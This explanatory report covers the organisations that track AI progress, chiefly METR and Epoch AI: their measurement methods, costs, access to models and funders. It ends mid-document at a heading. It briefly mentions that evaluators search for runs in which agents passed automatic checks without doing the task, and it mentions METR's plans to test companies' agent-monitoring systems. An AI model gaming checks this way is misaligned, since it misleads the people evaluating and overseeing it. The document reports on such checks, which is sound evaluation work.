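# The organisations that track AI progress: their funding, their access to models and the risk of gaps

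## What does it take to keep an AI measurement series running?

Governments, investors and the press follow the progress of artificial intelligence largely through figures from a handful of organisations. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, gathers data on AI models, chips and data centres. METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI systems can do without human help. Stanford University publishes a yearly report called the AI Index, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an observatory of AI policy. The British and US governments also have testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took the name CAISSI in 2026. All of these organisations need funding, and some also need the cooperation of developers, the companies that train advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic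 and Google.

These organisations publish much of their work as series, which are measurements repeated over time by a stated method so that readers can compare the values. A monthly unemployment rate and a yearly count of AI laws are both series, but a test report on a single model is not. The organisation that collects, updates and publishes a series is its maintainer.

### Why one evaluation cannot show a trend

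A trend needs at least two scores that mean the same thing, so they can't come from different tests. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025 on MMLU, an exam covering subjects from history to law. The best model that year on a newer exam, Humanity's Last Exam, scored 13.4%. The newer exam is harder, but nobody can say how much harder, so the two scores don't show whether AI improved.

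METR avoids this problem by measuring the length of a task by how long it takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each of its test tasks. For most tasks, the human baseline is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, then attempts each task several times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results, which gives the probability of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

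Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the series, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

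The scale places very different models on a common line. Lee lists GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 at 4 minutes, o1 at 40 minutes, GPT-5 at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. None of those numbers would suggest exponential growth on its own.

The newest point on such a line still warrants caution. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was double the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. Measuring later models the same way would settle the question, which is the practical reason to keep a series going after its headline result has been published.

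### The inputs, and how often a maintainer pays for them

A series that tests models needs skilled staff, test tasks with human baselines, computing and model usage, access to the models, and permission to publish. Some of these are needed again for every new model. Others also have to be renewed at times, even though they look like one-off investments.

A measurement series needs staff time for every new model. METR's evaluators set up access, learn how the model behaves on a small practice set, and choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). They then launch about 1,000 runs, restart those that break, and look for runs in which the model passed the automatic check without doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs. The runs take a day in theory, but METR reports that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks in practice. METR lists about 25 technical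 staff, and this series is only part of their work.

AI has not yet removed the need for these people. METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Tasks and human baselines come closest to being a one-off cost, because once a maintainer has timed people on a task, it can give that task to every later model. But the initial cost is high. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, assuming an experienced programmer would take a month off to produce it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a METR employee in a personal capacity,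 estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. At $50 an hour, those hours would cost only $160,000, so the higher figure must assume much more expensive specialists, many failed attempts, or both.

A measurement series is hard to keep running because tests become saturated. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it no longer distinguishes between strong models. On MMLU, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores have little room to rise. On METR's scale, saturation instead makes the estimates much more uncertain, because too few tasks remain that the model fails. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to something like 8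 or 20 hours.

A suite with many tasks can still fail to measure a strong model's limit if most of the tasks are short. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's method on the forum LessWrong, counted 228 tasks in the suite, of which 82 take a person under four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of those 82, so they are almost no help in finding its limit. The critics asked why METR did not simply buy more long tasks, since it had the money. A METR employee replied that money was not the only obstacle, since a new suite built with Epoch AI seemed to have become partly saturated during development. Another commenter estimated that METR's existing baselines, which are incomplete, took several researcher-years of work.

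The "one-off" payment therefore recurs, and it grows each time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) similarly argues that tests in general are becoming harder to make. They used to consist of text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that an expert could finish in several hours, but a test-maker now has to give up at least one of those conveniences. METR did so in November 2026, when it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their account of METR's latest results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities were getting harder to measure even with the new tasks.

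Testing each new model means paying again for computing and model usage, and the cost varies widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the developer platform Hugging Face, lists examples. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once. One pass through PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. A single pass is weak evidence, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Running each of the leaderboard's tests eight times instead of once would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard's maintainers have paused evaluations of new models while they work on reliability.

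A maintainer can save money in two ways, but both damage the series. The first is to cap spending on each run, but the result may then understate what the model can do. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* cites a machine-learning test whose tasks would each take hundreds of dollars of human labour, while the agents get a few dollars per run. The second is to wait for prices to fall. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the drop at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for a given level of performance. But once the test is cheap to run, the capability is cheap for everyone else too, and the measurement comes too late to serve as a warning.

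Published values need upkeep as well. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Older models moved less, so the correction changed the slope of the trend as well as its height. A maintainer can make that kind of correction from stored results. But when a maintainer adds new tasks, earlier models have to attempt them too to keep the old and new values comparable. The maintainer can test a retired model, one that its developer no longer offers, only if the developer makes an exception.

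Project grants can easily launch a measurement series but are less suited to maintaining one. A project grant pays for one named piece of work, while a recipient can spend general support on anything it does. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists both kinds of grant from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker: $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres in March 2026, and about $22.7 million in general support that October. Reruns, corrections and replacement tasks three years after launch are harder to describe as a project, so a maintainer without general support has to find someone willing to fund them specifically.

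### Series by the access they need

Some series hardly depend on access or permission to publish, while others cannot run without them. The difference is where their source material is held.

Some series draw on public records, such as laws passed, money invested, and the computing power used to train a model, where the developer has disclosed it or outsiders can estimate it. The *AI Index*, published since 2017 by Stanford HAI, a university institute, is largely of this kind. Its staff collect and check data that mostly exist already, so they don't need access from developers. Stanford HAI relies on philanthropy, so a loss of donors could end the Index. The records could also become less complete. Stanford HAI describes AI as a field in which "data transparency is declining", and a compiler of public records can do little if a company stops disclosing. The Index could still count laws if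 that happened, but its figures for training compute would become guesswork.

Other series cover released models, which any customer can use. Examples are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. To test released models, a maintainer needs an account and a budget. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. The most common threat to these series is lack of capacity. In mid-2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time horizon, and warned readers not to treat its coverage as complete. Each of those was a gap, meaning a model or period for which a series has no published value. Saturation, where models become too capable for the tests to measure reliably, is a slower threat. Until METR extended its tasks,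 it marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Maintainers can keep publishing a saturated series for some time.

The remaining kind of measurement needs unreleased models or a company's own records. Pre-release access lets outsiders test a model before the public can use it. METR had this access to GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Employee-like access goes further and lets evaluators use a developer's internal tools and models much as its staff do.

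The fullest recent study based on company records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to data on its training runs, computing use and internal models' test scores, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

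The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading does not hold once internal models are included. If he is right, a series that covers only released models can miss a change of pace while it is happening.

The assessment is not yet a series, however, because it covers only one company at one date. It will become a series only if Anthropic opens comparable records again. A comparison across the industry would need its competitors to do the same, and any of these companies, including Anthropic, can decline.

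Anthropic also had the right to remove passages from the report before publication. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that passages had been removed and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that connects them.

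### Three ways a series can stop

A measurement series can stop because its funding ends, because the organisation running it loses access to the models, or because somebody forbids publication. At first these cases look the same to outsiders, since a new model comes out and no result is published, but they differ in who still knows how the model performed.

When the money ends, the maintainer stops taking measurements, but few would close a series overnight. They would more likely skip one model, then several, or postpone new tasks, and the series would deteriorate before anyone announced its end.

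When access ends, a maintainer may still have staff, tasks and funds but nothing to test. The developer can continue to measure its own models, but the results stay inside the company. A maintainer can also lose financial support and access together. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for the use of a model). If a developer withdrew its free tokens, METR could still test that developer's released models, but it would have to pay like any other customer.

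When somebody forbids publication of a finished evaluation, the evaluators and whoever gave the order know the result, but the public and other researchers do not. Redaction hides part of a report from them, and the halt to the US centre's public evaluations in June 2026 hid the results of a whole programme. More donations would not bring such a series back, because the authority that controls publication would have to allow it.

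## Who maintains the main series, and how far do they rely on one another?

The table shows how the six main maintainers differ in legal form, in how they produce their figures and in what they need from developers.

| Maintainer | Founded; legal form | Main output | Updates | Where the figures come from | Access needed from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2023; US nonprofit | Time horizon | Irregular, as models come out | Its own test runs, set against human working times | Released models; sometimes unreleased ones |
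| Epoch AI | 2022; US nonprofit | Data on models, computing power, chips and data centres; Epoch Capabilities Index | Continuous | Company disclosures, its own estimates, test scores | Released models and public disclosures |
| AI Index | 2017; project of Stanford University | Annual report | Yearly, in spring | Data that mostly come from other organisations | None directly |
| OECD observatory | 2020; part of the OECD | Policy database; incident monitor | Continuous | Governments' reports and news articles | None |
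| AISI | 2023; part of the UK science ministry | Trend reports and test reports | Occasional | Its own tests | Released and unreleased models |
| CAISI | 2023; part of the US Commerce Department | Reports on individual models | Model by model, until June 2026 | Its own tests | Released and unreleased models |

### METR's time horizon, step by step

METR has been a separate nonprofit since December 2023, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter. METR calculates a time horizon by comparing an AI agent's success rate with the time people need for the same tasks.

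The contractors METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. They don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks their times overstate what somebody familiar with the work would need. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed to check that the task worked.

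The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, within a limit on time and tokens. The logistic curve that METR fits to the results has this form:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%.

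Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The curve predicts 86% success on 15-minute tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, would be 24 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

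METR published version 1.0 of the series in March 2025, covering models going back to 2019. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), contractors had mostly needed eight hours or less for its tasks, so the suite was running out of tasks hard enough for new models. Version 1.1, from early 2026, kept the method but added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

The new version also strengthened the case that progress had sped up. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled every year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum commentary on version 1.1, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It said that METR's choice of tasks might have produced the difference, since the suite covers mainly coding, which developers concentrate on. The four-month doubling time that some press reports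 now attribute to the "original" chart describes recent models, not the trend since 2019.

Two outside reanalyses suggest that the trend is more dependable than any single value. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where it comes from few attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who give up would presumably have needed longer. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time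 too. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out, and testing for it would take data that METR has not released.

The other reanalysis makes the trend harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 one of about 40, so most of the gap between them falls within the range where difficulty barely changes, and part of the apparent leap may reflect the tasks more than the models. Even if the human times were fully corrected, the same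 doubling time could represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

METR has no fixed timetable. Between March 2025 and May 2026, the intervals between updates in its log ranged from one day to ten weeks. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR added it on 3 February 2026. METR had tested GPT-5 before release and added it the same week that OpenAI launched it. METR prioritises evaluations that feed into assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, but it also tests some models out of curiosity. The models in the series are therefore not a random sample, and readers cannot infer how capable a model is from its absence.

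### What METR had to add in November 2026

METR's larger suite soon became inadequate. In early March, soon after joining METR's staff, Cotra (2026) described it as "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 8 May, when version 1.1 had been in use for little more than three months, METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models and concentrates on abilities that matter for automating AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on press coverage of the update, reports that the exponential trend continued on the longer tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the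 end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. If a working week is about 40 hours, models reached her 80th percentile more than a month before the end of the year, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

Longer tasks brought a new weakness, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. An expert can guess that a task would take a week without anyone doing it, so METR can add tasks faster and more cheaply. But the whole scale is based on human working time, which METR is now largely estimating at the upper end. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shows how much a consistent error in those guesses could matter. METR could check some of them by paying people to do a sample of the long tasks, at the costs described in the previous section.

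METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. One was the evaluation-design task on which no model produced anything that METR's staff found useful. Newsroom America reports that models had still improved on it, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, told MIT Technology Review that hard-to-verify tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

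These tasks change the work of maintaining the series. A program can check whether code passes its tests, and can repeat the check for every later model with almost no extra effort. When researchers grade the output, each new model takes up more of their time, and METR also has to keep its graders' standards constant from year to year. Otherwise, scores could rise simply because the graders had become more lenient.

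METR had good reason to accept that burden, since its older tasks probably overstate what models can do in ordinary jobs. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks set by its own employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal also describes a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At 80% success, Naam put the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about 5 and 11 hours, which is 33 and 41 times higher. Some of that gap must come from differences between the tasks, because employees hand over work that depends on context, while METR's tasks are self-contained. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

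### Epoch AI's estimates and its index

Epoch AI tracks a wider range of subjects than METR, and much of its work involves no testing. Its datasets cover AI models, data centres, chip sales, AI companies and public opinion on AI use. The database of models matters most to other maintainers because it estimates how much computing power was used to train each model.

Epoch's researchers can estimate training compute in two main ways. If they know how many parameters (adjustable values) a model has and how many tokens of text it was trained on, they multiply the two numbers together and then by six, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved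 in practice and the length of the training run.

Both methods need facts that developers increasingly keep secret. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the largest companies are withholding training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 points in a year, and companies often disclosed least about the most capable models. Epoch can still estimate compute from indirect evidence, but even if no developer refuses it anything, its estimates become least certain for the models readers most want to know about.

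The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with a different problem, which is that models sit different tests and old tests saturate. Its statistical model, which comes from the theory of exams, estimates an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every test at the same time:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models link the tests together. This makes the index easier to maintain than a single fixed test, because Epoch can drop a saturated test and add a harder one without restarting the index. However, the units have no everyday meaning, so a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any amount of work. Each new test can also slightly shift the estimates for older models.

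A high rank on the index also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead the index.

### The compilers and the government testers

The AI Index began in 2017, two years before Stanford founded HAI, the institute that now produces it. The 2026 report was the ninth edition in ten years, since no edition was dated 2020. The Index's staff compile figures on investment, research, jobs, laws, public opinion and technical performance. According to Lynch's summary of the 2026 edition, global corporate investment was $581.7 billion in 2025, the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and agents' success rate on the Terminal-Bench test rose from 20% to 77.3% in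 a year.

Annual publication suits data on investment and migration better than data on capabilities. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold between editions. Lynch reported that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7% in March 2026, but the lead in that ranking had changed hands several times since early 2025, so the figure will be of little help in judging who leads in December.

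The OECD opened its AI observatory in 2020, the year after its member countries agreed a set of principles for AI. Its policy database relies largely on what governments report about their own strategies, laws and programmes. Its incident monitor uses software to search news articles for cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and groups articles about the same event. Neither depends on access from developers, so no company can end them by withdrawing it. But a government may describe a programme that it never carried out, and the incident count can rise because journalists are writing more about AI, even if AI is causing no more harm.

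AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023, runs its own tests on models, some of them unreleased. Its first public report on trends, published in December 2025, combined two years of results from more than 30 models. AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. METR's recent doubling times were about half as long, but METR tests mainly software work, so the two estimates need not conflict.

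CAISI published reports on individual models, each comparing the model with its rivals at one date. It did not run a regular public series.

### How many independent observations are there?

When several maintainers report the same figure, readers can treat this as confirmation only if the maintainers did not get the figure from one another and the same error could not have affected them all.

The AI Index, which Stanford publishes, takes its data on notable models and their training compute from Epoch AI, so the two are in effect one source on training compute. Epoch also lists the Index as a partner in 2024 and 2025 for a joint report on the cost of developing AI and an investigation of AI applications. A newspaper that finds the same compute trend in both places doesn't have independent confirmation of it. If Epoch has overestimated the compute behind a secretive company's model, the Index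 repeats the error.

More organisations track capabilities, but their work overlaps. METR, Epoch and AISI use different tests and do much of the testing themselves, so a badly written task in METR's suite doesn't affect AISI's results. However, METR and Epoch both run tests with Inspect, free software that AISI developed, and a fault in it could affect all three. Epoch also lists METR as a partner in 2025 for building a software engineering benchmark, so a success on that benchmark would not be separate evidence for each of them.

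METR's best-known recent finding, that progress at Anthropic has sped up, also relies on Epoch's scale. Mowshowitz notes that the faster pace appears as roughly doubled progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025. Saying that progress has doubled assumes that a point on the index means the same at the top of the scale as further down. The Epoch index and the METR assessment share that assumption, so neither can be used to confirm the other on this.

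Agreement between METR's time horizon and Epoch's index is better evidence, since METR uses tasks that humans have been timed on and Epoch combines many other tests. But both cover much the same models, and developers train those models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Test-makers also tend to write tests that current models narrowly fail and the next generation soon passes. Both series could therefore show an acceleration in 2024 because of what developers trained for and what testers chose to measure, even if general ability changed less than either series suggests.

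Policy and incident data rely less on one another. The AI Index and the OECD count laws and policies in different ways, so a disagreement between them can reveal a mistake. For incidents, the Index has used a database that volunteers and editors build from submitted reports, while the OECD searches the news automatically. Both sources of incident data still depend largely on what journalists cover.

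If Epoch AI closed, the AI Index would lose its main source on models and compute, and METR would lose the scale it used to measure Anthropic's pace. If the AI Index closed, Epoch would lose a partner and a large audience but could go on producing its data. By this measure, the AI Index, though the best-known annual report, is easier to replace than the Epoch database behind it. If METR closed, nobody else would be ready to continue its time-horizon measurements, although the analysis code and much of the data are public.

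The organisations also have institutional ties. METR names AISI as a partner and financial supporter, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which Epoch AI also advises. The field is small enough that two maintainers may well have consulted the same people, though none of this shows that anyone has altered a result.

### Changes of staff and leadership

Researchers also move between these organisations. Cotra came to METR from Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest donor. Jean-Stanislas Denain, now on METR's technical staff, previously worked at Epoch AI. The economist Tom Cunningham joined METR after leaving OpenAI in 2025. Such moves spread scarce skills, but they also make maintainers more likely to share assumptions.

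METR has had to pass its methods on to new people quickly. The November 2026 update names eleven contributors. Four of them, Megan Kinniment, Brian Goodrich, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, also co-wrote the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, along with 21 others. When newcomers fill most of the key roles, a series depends on good records of small decisions, such as when a run counts as cheating or which scaffold suits which model.

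Three prominent researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left Epoch AI in April 2025 and founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and says it aims to automate all work. Besiroglu was a co-founder and associate director of Epoch. The skills needed to test AI agents well are also useful for training them, so nonprofits have to compete for staff with companies that can offer shares. The departures drew criticism from people who had valued Epoch as a neutral source. Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and says that its staff are divided on the question.

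The computer scientist Yolanda Gil now co-chairs the AI Index with Ray Perrault. She replaced Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who remains on the steering committee, as does James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. A new editor has replaced Nestor Maslej, who edited the 2025 edition. In January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced that six people were joining the committee and two were leaving, which brought it to 18 members. One of the new members, Elham Tabassi, had been chief AI adviser at the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

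## Who pays for Epoch AI and METR?

Epoch AI and METR are funded mainly by donations, and both raised unusually large sums in 2026. Epoch gets nearly all its listed donations from one grant-maker, and it also sells research to AI developers. METR has more listed donors and refuses money from AI developers and their employees, but it accepts free use of the developers' models.

### Epoch AI's donors

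Epoch AI lists its donations of $70,000 or more and gives the amounts for all but one donor.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
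| Coefficient Giving | March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics test |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data-centre tracker |
| Coefficient Giving | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $195,000 and $451,000 | General support |
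| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 and September 2025 | $80,000 and $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 | General support |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 | Robotics research |
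| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not stated | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |

Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises several donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's nine grants to Epoch add up to $47,845,707, and all donations with stated amounts add up to $50,056,707. Coefficient's share is therefore:

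47,845,707 / 50,056,707 ≈ 95.6%

The October 2026 grant makes up almost half of Coefficient's total, but without it Coefficient's share of Epoch's funding would still be 92%. The second-largest source is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $600,000 directly and finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $646,000. Together, those gifts come to about 2.5% of Epoch's total.

The 96% is Coefficient's share of Epoch's listed donations since 2022, not of its total income. It excludes gifts below $70,000 and the Schmidt Sciences grant. If that grant was $1 million, for example, Coefficient's share would be 94%. The figure also excludes Epoch's paid contracts, which could lower the share more, but Epoch does not publish what it charges. Coefficient's share of total income would be 80% if Epoch had received about $9.8 million from contracts and other unlisted sources. That is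 possible over four years, but Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

The 96% may not all come from one couple's fortune. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Epoch still relied on Coefficient's judgment for nearly all of its funding.

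The money at least comes with few restrictions. Only about $3.4 million of Coefficient's total is for named projects, so Epoch can spend the remaining $44.4 million or so on corrections, reruns and other routine upkeep.

### What Epoch sells, and what it owns

Epoch also lists 17 collaborations and consultations, and says it may omit those worth less than $30,000. Eight of the 17 are with developers:

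- For OpenAI, Epoch developed FrontierMath, which later caused a dispute over OpenAI's role. In 2026 it also audited the test's data and worked on a verifier for a set of open problems.
- For Google DeepMind, it evaluated models, co-wrote a report and tested an AI mathematician on FrontierMath.
- For xAI, it evaluated models.
- For Anthropic, it ran a small pilot of a new benchmark.

Epoch's clients also include investors. It consulted for an AI lab at Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund, and researched trends in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Its government clients include the European AI Office and the UK's science ministry, which AISI is part of. Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, studied the electricity needs of AI training.

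Epoch aims to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors do not subsidise its clients. It puts any profit back into its work, mainly its public research. It prefers projects with public results, though it makes exceptions for sensitive government work, and it asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

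These contracts make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the companies whose progress it measures. Critics argue that such money can bias findings. A developer can also stop buying evaluations at any time, and a contract to test one company's model pays for little of the work on a public database.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. The aim is to have more money if AI advances faster than expected, which is when its work would matter most. But a slump in the AI industry could reduce Epoch's savings and its donors' wealth at the same time.

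### METR's income

METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the nonprofit TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, from October 2024, describes about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous AI capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. The Audacious donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, who mostly give to causes other than AI. Their support helps balance funding from donors whose money comes from the AI industry, but the Audacious Project picks new grantees every year, so METR can't assume it will get more.

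METR announced in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In a progress report the previous November, METR (2025) had told donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, or $15 million in all. The commitments were nearly five times that total, although donors may pay them over several years.

This money has to cover more than the time-horizon series. METR also plans to track whether AI is speeding up its own development, test the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents, assess risks and investigate incidents. Investigating a serious incident is likely to seem more urgent than rerunning old models on new tasks, so the time-horizon series could be short of staff even while METR is well funded overall.

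METR names many supporters, but without amounts, so nobody can use its list to repeat the calculation for Epoch. The named supporters fall into several groups:

- foundations, including the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Astralis Foundation
- funds that pool or direct other people's donations, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden
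- individuals, among them Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston and people from the trading firm Jane Street
- donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Coefficient Giving isn't named on METR's list of funders, which ends with "many others". The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch. Judging by the two lists, Epoch would suffer far more than METR if Coefficient stopped funding AI measurement.

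METR's government income comes from AISI and from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR calls the contract a small part of its income.

Free model usage is harder to value. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR listed this free usage as one of its "conflicting incentives" and said that several developers gave it free access even when it was not evaluating their models. A donor can pay for usage instead, as Coefficient did with its $600,000 grant for Epoch's computing, though METR's long agent runs may well cost more.

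### How METR tightened its rule on gifts

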